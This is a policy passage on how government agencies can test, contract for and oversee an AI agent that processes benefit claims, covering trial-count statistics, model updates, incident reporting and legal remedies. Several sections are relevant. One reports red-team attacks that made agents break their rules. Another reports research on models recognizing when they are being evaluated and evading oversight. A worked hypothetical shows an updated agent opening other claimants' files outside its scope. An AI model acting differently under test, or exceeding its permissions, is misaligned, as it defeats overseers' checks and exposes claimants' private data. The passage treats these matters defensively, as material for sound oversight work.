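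The agency will probably need more than one checker for the benefits agent. It could use CAISI's guidelines to plan the tests, then hire a laboratory of its own choosing to run them on the delivered version and look for flaws in the safety case. The model maker's latest outside audit would be useful background if the maker will share it. Schoemaker recommends using private auditors in much this way to make up for the shortage of federal staff, while leaving final approval with the government. The contracting officer should therefore receive the laboratory's full report while there is still time in the schedule to refuse acceptance.

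## How much testing can show

Suppose a seller reports that its benefits agent completed 500 test tasks without an out-of-scope action. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the agent meets the contract's limit of 1 in 1,000. An agent that acted out of scope in 1 task in 500, twice the limit, would have a 37% chance of producing the same result.

### From a failure rate to a number of trials

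An agent that fails on a share *p* of its tasks has a 1 − *p* chance of getting through one task without a failure. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances on another, its chance of getting through *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At confidence *c*, an agent with a failure rate of *p* or worse may have at most a 1 − *c* chance of passing, which is 5% at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *c* and taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials:

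> n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Rounding up gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | At 50% confidence | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate, a calculation simple enough to check a seller's claims during a meeting. A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

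The benefits agent therefore needs 299 successful stop trials and 2,995 tasks without an out-of-scope action. Both are feasible. If each stop trial takes ten minutes, including the restart, the trials take about 50 hours. The agency handles 2,000 claims a day, so the 2,995 tasks take about a day and a half, though someone also has to check the logs.

### What one failure costs

If the agent opens the wrong file once during the 2,995 tasks, it may still meet the limit, but the test shows this with about 80% confidence instead of 95%.

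A test that allows one failure has to be longer. The chance of seeing at most one failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at 4,742 tasks, 58% more than if no failures were allowed. For the stop requirement, allowing one failure raises the number of trials from 299 to 473.

The longer test can be worth the money to an honest seller, because a good agent can fail the short one through bad luck:

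| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks has half the failure rate the contract allows, yet it would probably fail all three tests. A seller therefore needs either an agent that fails far less often than the limit or a much longer test, and should work this out before agreeing to a fixed price.

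The parties have to choose a row before testing starts. If the seller can run the short test and extend it to 4,742 tasks only after a failure, an agent exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If that agent instead gets ten separate tries at the short test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once, so the agency needs a report of every run.

### Related test cases count for less

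All of these numbers assume independent tasks, which test writers seldom produce. To get 2,995 claims with less work, a seller might write 150 scenarios and make about 20 variants of each by changing names, dates and amounts. If the agent handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the other 19 too, so they add less information than 19 new scenarios would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same scenario. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means the variants always pass or fail together. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Dividing 2,995 by 2.9 gives the equivalent of about 1,033 independent tasks.

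A test with no failures on 1,033 tasks supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 345, not 1 in 1,000. The seller could support the 1 in 1,000 limit with about 8,700 tasks of the same kind, but it would do better to write more scenarios. With only two variants of each scenario, the design effect is 1.1 and about 3,300 tasks are enough, though they require about 1,650 scenarios.

The correction is approximate because statisticians developed it for estimating averages, not for tests with no failures. The agency also can't estimate the correlation from such a test, because every result is the same. It could use results from an earlier version that did fail, or assume a fairly high correlation and require more scenarios.

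Stop trials have the same weakness. If testers press stop 299 times on one quiet Sunday, the results show little about whether it works under other conditions. Spreading the trials over different days, workloads and types of claim takes little extra effort and makes the results much less dependent on one set of conditions.

### The classic limits

Engineers studied these problems long before AI agents were on the market. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers systems such as flight controls, for which the allowed chance of failure might be one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. A system that reliable fails about once in 10 billion hours on average, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

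They also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line to predict later failure rates. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. A seller that shows an agency a steeply falling error curve is offering the same kind of extrapolation, because nobody has measured the part of the curve that matters.

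Redundancy did not fix the calculation either. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, evidently because separate programmers find the same things difficult.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defense laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify claims of only "relatively modest" reliability levels.

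An agency can test the benefits agent faster than flight controls because it can run many copies of the agent at once on a copy of the agency's records. Three million tasks need not take the four years they would take in normal operation. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems like this, which receive inputs slowly in use but which engineers can test quickly. The hard part is writing three million realistic claims that differ in the ways that matter and deciding whether the agent handled each one correctly. The NASA researchers also warned that this checking often takes longer than running the program.

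Driverless cars are the best-known modern example. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula for failure-free trials to American roads, where human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

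Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would rule out an injury rate as high as the human one.

Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own by the end of 2015. Its successor, Waymo, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo (2026) reported a rate of more than 4 million miles a week that month, so the company must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

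But that did not prove the claim about deaths. The proof requires 275 million miles without a death, and Clubic reports that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change, as the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), but Waymo added airports and new areas while it was accumulating miles.

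Waymo can say much more about injuries. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is supported by American car insurers, separately studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is strong evidence, and nearly all of it came from using the cars rather than testing them beforehand.

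### Simulation, staged use and prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, but warned that some uncertainty would remain. A benefits agency can use all three methods more easily than a carmaker.

Simulation lets testers create rare or dangerous conditions. An agency can copy its records system, fill it with invented claimants, and see what an AI agent does when the database fails halfway through a batch, without putting anyone's real payments at risk.

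A simulated task counts as a full trial only if the simulation includes whatever makes the agent fail in real work. If real claimants upload crooked photographs of their leases and the simulation uses clean text, even 30,000 simulated claims won't show how the agent handles the photographs. Simulated claims from one generator also tend to resemble each other, so the design effect may be large. Before relying on the simulation, the agency should run a few hundred real claims both in the simulation and under real conditions, and compare the results.

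Staged use lets an agency gather evidence from ordinary work while limiting the damage. The agency might start with 3,000 tasks in which a caseworker approves every change. If the logs contain no out-of-scope actions, this supports the limit of 1 in 1,000. The agency could then allow 30,000 tasks with an overnight delay before changes take effect. That stage would last 15 days at full volume and, if it also had no out-of-scope actions, would support a limit of about 1 in 10,000.

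The stages protect claimants only if the safeguards work. An agent at the contract's limit would produce about 30 out-of-scope actions in 30,000 tasks, and the overnight check has to catch the harmful ones. The method also depends on detecting failures. If reviewers and logs miss half of them, a run with no detected failures has to cover 5,990 tasks instead of 2,995 to support the same limit.

Agencies can also learn from less serious failures, much as analysts of driverless cars count injuries because deaths are too rare to tell them much. Blocked attempts to open bank records, for example, are more common than stolen payments and worth counting. But fewer blocked attempts don't guarantee fewer stolen payments, because the two may have different causes.

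Prior evidence can shorten a test considerably. The RAND calculation holds if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety, as Strigini noted, but a buyer usually has some other evidence.

Suppose experience with similar agents suggests an 80% chance that this one is good, meaning it fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks, and a 20% chance that it is bad, meaning it fails on 1 in 200. A good agent would complete 500 tasks without a failure about 95% of the time, and a bad one about 8% of the time. If the agent completes all 500 without a failure, the chance that it is good rises from 80% to about 98% under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence).

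Much of this confidence comes from the starting assumption, which is why 500 tasks can seem as informative as thousands. With a starting chance of 20%, the same test would leave the agency only about 74% confident. The example also leaves out agents of middling quality, which are harder to tell from good ones. Sellers will naturally propose an optimistic starting chance, so the agency should choose the number itself and write down why before anyone sees the results.

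Evidence about the design is often better still. Nobody needs three million claims to establish that the agent's account can't reach bank records.

### Why a good score may not predict use

The formula shows how likely an agent is to fail on more tasks *like the ones in the test*. Four problems can make real work differ from the test, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix any of them.

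When test tasks don't represent an agency's own work, a good average result can hide poor performance in a particular place. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall but 4% more often in Austin, according to Clubic. A city that bought the service because of the average could have got worse results than it expected. A benefits agency can best protect itself by drawing test claims at random from its own recent work, with enough extra claims from any group that has its own limit.

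A test can use the right tasks and still measure the wrong thing. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group that studied defense testing of AI, notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. An agent could read 99.9% of form fields correctly and still delay many renewals if the fields it misreads determine eligibility.

**Adversaries.** A failure rate measured on ordinary claims doesn't apply when a fraudster keeps trying new wordings until one works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Only about 3% of the attempts (about 60,000 of 1.8 million) made an agent break its rules, but nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 100 attempts.

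The agency therefore needs a separate test in which skilled people try to break the agent for a fixed number of hours. If they find nothing in 200 hours, the agency has a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes but not a failure rate, and a better attacker may still succeed in ten hours.

**Flawed benchmarks.** A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with an answer key, and the key may be wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked 5,700 questions from a widely used test of general knowledge and estimated that about 6.5% of the full set contained errors. Of the virology questions checked, 57% contained errors. Such a test can't show that a model's error rate is as low as 1 in 1,000, because the mistakes in the key would far outnumber the model's. A public benchmark may also be in the model's training data, in which case the score partly measures memory.

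**Recognizing a test.** For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people. Both the model and the people did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats.

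The study measured whether models could recognize tests, which doesn't prove that they acted differently when they did. It is also more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at recognizing tests. Researchers have separately found that some models evade human oversight in some experiments. These findings are a good reason not to fully trust a test that finds no problems with an agent, especially if the test looks artificial.

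An agency can check whether an AI agent behaves differently in tests and in real work without knowing why. It can place disguised test claims in the normal queue, and compare results from the formal test with those from the first weeks of supervised use. Suppose the agent took no out-of-scope actions in 2,995 test tasks but 12 in its first 3,000 live ones. If the true rates were equal, the chance of all 12 falling in the live work would be about 1 in 4,000. The agent may have recognized the test, or the test claims may have been too easy. In either case, the agency should stop relying on the test score.

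### What the Defense Department tells its testers

Department of Defense guidance addresses several of these problems. The department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defense information center. The most relevant rules for testing under realistic conditions are *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, and its parent policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

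The manual's best idea is that the government's testers must keep an independent set of data that the developer never sees. Developers use some data to train a model and some to tune it, and they share a further set with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The independent set can't contain any example from these other sets. It has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

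Testers must then evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its users. They check whether users can predict what the system will do and recognize unexpected behavior in time to react. Any simulation that supports the evaluation must go through a formal process of verification, validation and accreditation. The manual also calls for measures of how well the test data covers real operating conditions, a sensible guard against relying on many variants of the same scenario.

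Test organizations are to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's training data, the model's learned parameters and its training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own results. They also need the developer's safety documentation. A company that builds a target-recognition model for the Army can agree to this, but one that sells access to a commercial language model probably won't hand over its parameters. A program office should therefore find out before award what it can get.

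The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. Its largest gap is that it explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. A spare-parts agent built on a language model would fall outside it, as would the systems that the department has been buying most eagerly. The manual also sets no failure rate and no minimum number of trials, so each program has to choose its own.

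Two guidebooks offer practitioners some detailed advice but do not set requirements. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, when engineers can still fix the problems they find. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems, completed in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025), ties such testing to the directive on autonomous weapons.

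The Department of Defense's testing office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urged the department to treat testing as a process that starts early in a system's life rather than as a single event.

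*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), from the department's operational test office, points out that many methods from AI research are inadequate for defense programs because one organization develops the system and another tests it. A government tester who wants to know why a model failed may have to negotiate for training data that a researcher could inspect directly.

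### Thresholds that testing alone can support

A contracting officer choosing a limit for the benefits agent can start by checking how many trials each limit would require. The table assumes 95% confidence, no failures, and independent tasks that resemble the agency's real work.

| Limit in the contract | Trials needed | Time at 2,000 tasks a day | Can testing alone support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
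| 1 in 100 | 299 | A few hours | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 days | Yes, with enough different scenarios |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 days | Sometimes, if software can check the results |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5 months | Rarely before award, but possibly during staged use |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 4.1 years | Not in practice |
| Never | No number is enough | None | No |

Testing can feasibly verify both the stop requirement and the out-of-scope limit, which is partly why they make good contract terms. The time column is misleading for stop trials because each one interrupts the agent, which must then be restarted. Showing that stops fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts would take nearly 30,000 trials, or about 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. The agency's own means of disabling the agent's account is therefore a much less time-consuming safeguard.

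For limits of 1 in 100,000 or stricter, the contract should state what other evidence it accepts, such as access settings, a delay before changes take effect, or a clean record from supervised use. An officer who sets a limit of 1 in a million and asks only for a test report will receive either no acceptable offers or one from a seller that hasn't calculated how much testing the limit requires.

A contract should say "never" only where the system's design can enforce it. The agency can require that the agent never change a bank account, because it can deny the agent access. The design can't prevent every misread form, so for those errors the agency needs a maximum error rate it can test and a way to correct the claims that the agent gets wrong.

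## Model updates, incidents and remedies after award

Test results for version 3.2 of the benefits agent stop applying when the seller replaces the model. They may also stop applying when the agency adds a tool or data source. If the agency lets the agent search a second database for missing documents, for example, the agent can open files that none of the test claims involved.

An agency can also drift into using a system outside its operating envelope without anyone deciding to do so. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to find disaster damage in aerial images, and its officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwellings. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They didn't document the problem with dwellings, although FEMA staff elsewhere in the country could use the same contract.

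The agency needs a way to accept model updates without losing the value of its earlier tests. If it refuses all updates, the old model will keep its known faults, and its maker will eventually retire it.

### A procedure for changes

The agency should first freeze the accepted version by recording the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and data sources, and allowing changes to them only through the procedure. Model makers often sell access under a name that always points to their newest version, so the contract should require a fixed version wherever the maker offers one.

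When someone proposes a change, the parties classify it:

| Change | Example | What to rerun | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on behavior | New billing page | Nothing, but record the change | Seller |
| Narrow | New wording for one letter | Tests of that letter and a short general test | Seller, with notice to the agency |
| New model | The maker's next version | All scope and stop tests, and planted errors | Agency |
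| New tool, permission or data | Access to a second database | Hazard analysis, then every test the change could affect | Agency |
| Wider use | Handwritten claims in Spanish | Tests on a new set of claims | Agency |
| Emergency | Repair of a security hole | Short general test at once, the rest within ten days | Supervisor, then agency |

A seller will usually prefer the classification that requires the fewest tests, so the contract should classify a change by which parts of the system it affects rather than by the seller's view of its importance.

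The seller or a laboratory then reruns the selected tests on claims that the seller has not seen. Even if every test is conducted honestly, a seller that submits enough bad versions will eventually get one through by luck, as it could by retesting a single version. The agency should count the rejected versions and ask for a longer test after several failures.

Next, the agency compares the results with the accepted baseline. Suppose version 3.2 had no out-of-scope actions in 2,995 tasks and the new version has three. If their true rates were equal, the chance of all three falling on the new version would be 1 in 8, so the test does not clearly show that the new version is worse. The new version still fails, because the test allowed no out-of-scope actions. A contract that accepted any version "not significantly worse" than the old one would reward the seller for running short tests, which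 rarely find significant differences.

The baseline should also stay the same from one update to the next. If each version's error rate may be 20% higher than the previous version's, five updates can raise it to about 2.5 times the original.

Finally, an agency official approves the change or the seller rolls it back. A rollback works only if the old version still exists, and the model's maker may have retired it. Under GSA's clause, a seller whose provider retires a model must make best efforts to provide access to the successor, according to Legal 500, but a successor is exactly what the agency has not yet tested. A contract could add:

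> The Contractor shall keep the accepted version available for 60 days after each change and shall restore it within four hours of the Government's request.

If the model's maker won't support this, the seller should disclose that before award, and the agency should plan to fall back on its staff.

### Preapproved changes to medical devices

Approving every update separately could take officials a lot of time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, and it now lets makers get some changes approved in advance. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that with these approvals, makers don't need a separate authorization for each significant change.

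The device maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the modifications, how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without another submission. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

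A plan for the benefits agent could cover new versions of the same maker's model, as long as the agent's tools and permissions stay the same. The methods would include 2,995 unseen tasks and 299 stop trials. The impact assessment would list what might get worse. For example, a model that is better at finding documents may look for them in more places. If a version passed, the seller could install it without waiting for a signature. New permissions and new kinds of claims would still need approval.

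The precedent fits less well when the seller buys its model from another company. A device maker that retrains its own model knows what data it added and why. The seller of a benefits agent may get a new general-purpose model with only a page of release notes, so it can't describe the modification in much detail and its plan has to rely more on the tests. The FDA also has specialist staff to review these plans, and many contracting offices don't.

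### An update that raises the out-of-scope rate

Suppose the benefits agent has acted out of scope in about 1 in 10,000 tasks since acceptance, or about once a week. The model's maker then releases a new version, and the seller wrongly classifies the change as narrow, so it runs 500 test tasks instead of 2,995.

The new model is more persistent than the old one. When a renewal lacks a document, it sometimes searches the files of other people at the same address, and it acts out of scope in 3 of every 1,000 tasks. It completes 500 tasks without a failure, which a model with this failure rate has a 22% chance of doing, and the seller installs it on a Monday.

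The agent now opens the wrong files in about six tasks a day. A simple program can compare each file the agent opens with the claim it is working on, and alert a supervisor at the third mismatch in a day. At the old rate, it would raise a false alarm about once in 870 workdays. At the new rate, it has a 94% chance of alerting the supervisor on Monday. Without it, the agency might never find out, because claimants can't see who opens their files, and after 20 workdays the agent would have opened the wrong files in about 120 tasks.

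| Duty | Who has it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agency and seller, each with its own monitoring | The agency's program raises the alarm on Monday afternoon |
| Stop | Supervisor | She halts the agent and sends new claims to caseworkers |
| Report | Supervisor to the contracting officer, seller to the agency | The seller delivers the logs and the 500-task test report within a day |
| Decide | Official responsible for the program | He rejects the new version, and the contracting officer directs the seller to restore version 3.2 |
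| Pay | Seller for the rollback and new tests | The agency pays its caseworkers unless the contract shifts that cost |

The agency and the seller could easily disagree about who pays for the caseworkers. At 15 cases an hour, a day's 2,000 claims take about 133 staff hours, or 17 people working a full day. At $50 an hour, three days without the agent would cost $20,000. The standard terms for commercial purchases, in FAR 52.212-4, generally protect a seller from liability for consequential damages caused by defects in accepted items, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Extra staff time probably counts as consequential damage. An agency that wants the seller to pay should add to the contract an express warranty covering that time, or a fixed credit for each day the agent is out of service.

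### What should count as an incident

No claimant lost money in this example, so a contract that required reports only of harm would not have required one here. Other triggers would have different gaps:

| Trigger | What it would miss | What it would over-report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a claimant | Wrongly opened files, and errors that have not hurt anyone yet | Late payments with other causes, such as lost mail |
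| Near miss | Errors that nobody catches | Routine corrections by caseworkers |
| Violation of authorized scope | Harmful errors within the agent's permissions, such as a wrong appeal deadline | Extra files opened with no consequence |
| Dangerous behavior in the seller's own testing | Anything the seller did not test for | Behavior that needs tools the delivered agent lacks |

If caseworkers correct ten proposed denials a day, requiring a report for each near miss would produce about 2,500 reports a year, and officials would soon stop reading them. A monthly count would be more useful, because a sudden increase may show that an update has gone wrong. Harm and completed scope violations are rarer and should be reported individually.

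The seller's test findings can warn the agency before a claimant is harmed, which is why the Banks–Gillibrand bill would make large defense contractors report worrying model behavior. But a seller that loses money whenever it reports a bad result will run fewer tests. The agency should base payments on live performance and impose no penalty for test findings the seller reports promptly. It can limit the reports to behavior the delivered agent could exhibit with its tools and permissions.

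Contracts can avoid some duplicate reporting. GSA's clause accepts certain reports that a company already files under federal cybersecurity rules, provided they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time (Mondaq). An agency could do the same for reports of dangerous behavior if state law or a future federal law requires them.

### Remedies, from correction to exclusion

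The government can enforce only what the contract requires. The Defense Department first funded Maven, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. FEMA bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract to save time, but the contract's terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after award.

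The mildest remedy is correction under FAR 52.212-4, which allows the government to require a seller to repair or replace a defective product, or perform a service again, at no extra charge. The government must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it, so an agency that ignores its logs may lose this right. It must also act before the item changes substantially for other reasons, which is difficult to apply to software that changes every month.

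If correction fails, the agency can **withhold or reduce payment**. The contract should set the reductions in advance so that the parties do not have to argue over the value of a wrongly opened file. For example, the seller might lose 10% of its monthly fee if the live out-of-scope rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, and 30% if it exceeds 1 in 200. With 40,000 tasks in a month, a good seller will seldom lose money through bad luck. The agency should calculate the rate from its own logs, because a seller that loses money when it finds violations has an incentive to search less thoroughly.

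**Suspending use** protects claimants immediately, unlike withholding money. GSA's clause allows it at any time, but the agency still has to process the day's claims. A partial suspension is often easier. In the example, the agency could stop the agent from handling renewals but let it keep changing addresses.

A contracting officer can also **terminate the contract for cause**, ordinarily after giving the seller notice and a chance to fix the problem. If a court later finds the termination unjustified, the government has to pay as though it had ended the contract for its own convenience. The government can defend a termination much more easily with a numerical limit and a test report showing that the agent violated it than with a complaint that the agent was unreliable.

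When the contract ends, GSA's clause requires the seller to delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned models, indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing (Legal 500). An officer who terminates a contract over a safety failure should first direct the seller in writing to keep this material, or the seller may properly delete the evidence.

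**Debarment** excludes a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. It requires a cause such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company. Six wrongly opened files would not justify debarment, but it might be justified if the company deliberately hid six hundred of them. Debarment doesn't automatically end existing contracts, so the agency would still have to deal with the agent it already has.

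### When a false assurance becomes a false claim

A seller whose agent exceeds the limit has breached its contract but has not necessarily committed fraud. The False Claims Act applies when a company knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Mondaq warned in its analysis of GSA's March draft that each noncompliant invoice could count as a separate false claim.

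A statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" payment or could influence it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement material in the contract does not by itself make it material. Courts also consider how the government behaves. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

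OMB's memo M-26-04 calls compliance with its neutrality principles "material to contract eligibility and payment". Mondaq interprets this wording as intended to support False Claims Act cases. It would help, but *Escobar* limits how much. The wording also doesn't cover stop times or out-of-scope actions. An agency that wants similar protection for its safety terms should make payment depend on them and enforce that condition. If the agency learns in March that the agent exceeds its limit but keeps paying the full fee until December, the seller will have a good defense.

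The knowledge standard covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove that the company specifically intended to defraud it, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness isn't enough. An executive who certifies a five-second stop after telling engineers not to run the test probably meets the standard, while one who relied on a careful test that happened to miss a fault probably doesn't.

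A cybersecurity case against LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics contractor, shows how requesting payment can expose a company to a fraud claim over controls it allegedly lacked. LOGZONE had given itself a perfect score of 110 for its security controls, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors later scored it at −170, on a scale that runs down to −203. The Justice Department alleged in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* that the company had requested payment on two Navy contracts without meeting their security requirements. LOGZONE settled in June 2026 without any finding of liability, so no court decided whether the alleged violations met the materiality and knowledge tests.

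A company can be liable for a false certification even if no attack or data breach occurs, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*. Similarly, a seller could be liable for a false stop-test certificate even if nobody ever needed to stop the agent. Liability can also pass to a company that buys the business. Mayer Brown (2026) describes an $8.4 million cybersecurity settlement in May 2025 in which the acquiring company had become the "successor in liability". Anyone buying an AI startup with federal contracts faces the same risk.

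Private citizens can sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. They filed 1,297 such cases in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq. In an AI case, the whistleblower might be an engineer who saw the system fail tests.

A false statement about an agent may be harder to prove than a false security score. Two honest tests of the same agent can produce different failure rates, so a certificate that the agent "meets the limit" leaves room for argument. The agency should ask for facts instead:

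> With each invoice, the Contractor shall state the model version in use, the date and size of its last scope test, and the number of failures.

If the seller in the example had tested the new version on 500 tasks but reported testing it on 2,995, a court could settle the matter without determining the agent's true rate.

### Sellers that do not control the model

Remedies against the seller may not reach the company that caused the problem. In its comments on GSA's June draft, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers (*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026)). A small seller may have only a standard online agreement with the model's developer and no power to negotiate it.

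The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked for a safe harbor from liability for contractors that fail to comply because a model provider refuses to change its terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. The September clause still leaves contractors responsible for models they don't control, according to Legal 500.

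The Coalition is right that a seller can't truthfully certify how a maker trained its model if the maker won't tell it. But a complete safe harbor would leave the agency with nobody to hold responsible, and it would favor sellers that choose uncooperative makers. The seller also controls a good deal. In the example, it could have blocked the agent from unrelated files, run the full test or kept the old version.

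A reasonable division of responsibility would make the seller responsible for its own controls, for testing each new model before use, and for passing on any warning from the model's maker within a day. The seller would not have to guarantee facts that only the maker knows, but it would have to identify those facts in its offer. The agency could then decide whether to accept the offer without those guarantees or prefer a competitor whose model maker is more cooperative.

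### Agencies that cannot switch

Even a clear breach may be hard to punish if the agency depends on the system. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which already uses AI to help assess benefit claims, told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award. A seller that expects the agency to need that long to replace it has little reason to fear termination. Even with other suppliers available, the Defense Department took more than six months to move most of its classified AI work off Claude.

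Dependence on an AI agent also weakens the other remedies. Officials will hesitate to suspend the agent if they no longer have 17 caseworkers to replace it. If they keep using it and paying in full, a later fraud case also becomes harder to win.

GSA's clause helps somewhat by requiring sellers to support the export of government data in open or standard formats. The exported data would include the claims, but a replacement agent would have its own model, instructions and faults, so the agency would have to test it from the beginning.

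The agency could do that testing before it needs the replacement. Maven's officials tried several AI vendors' products under small contracts before making larger commitments. A benefits agency could keep a second vendor under contract after award and give that vendor's agent 5% of the claims, or 100 a day, with a caseworker approving every change. At that rate, the second agent would complete 2,995 tasks in about six weeks.

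## Where the requirements slow adoption

The formal tests for the benefits agent take days, but getting the agent under contract could take much longer. Nobody seems to have measured how much time an AI safety requirement adds to a federal purchase. The closest evidence comes from two cybersecurity programs, CMMC and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. In both programs, a shortage of reviewers caused some of the delay.

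### From the first draft to the latest update

VA leaders told GAO that they estimated two years to award a contract, including an approval process that can take up to a year. They also blamed market research requirements for the delay. The approval process and the market research requirements would slow a purchase even if it had no safety terms.

Writing safety terms adds work, especially for an office that has never done it. All five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble defining AI requirements and finding technical experts. Officials buying an AI tool to detect cyber threats said poor access to data scientists and security experts had delayed their acquisition work. A VA team found its department's standard AI contract language outdated and had to develop better security terms itself.

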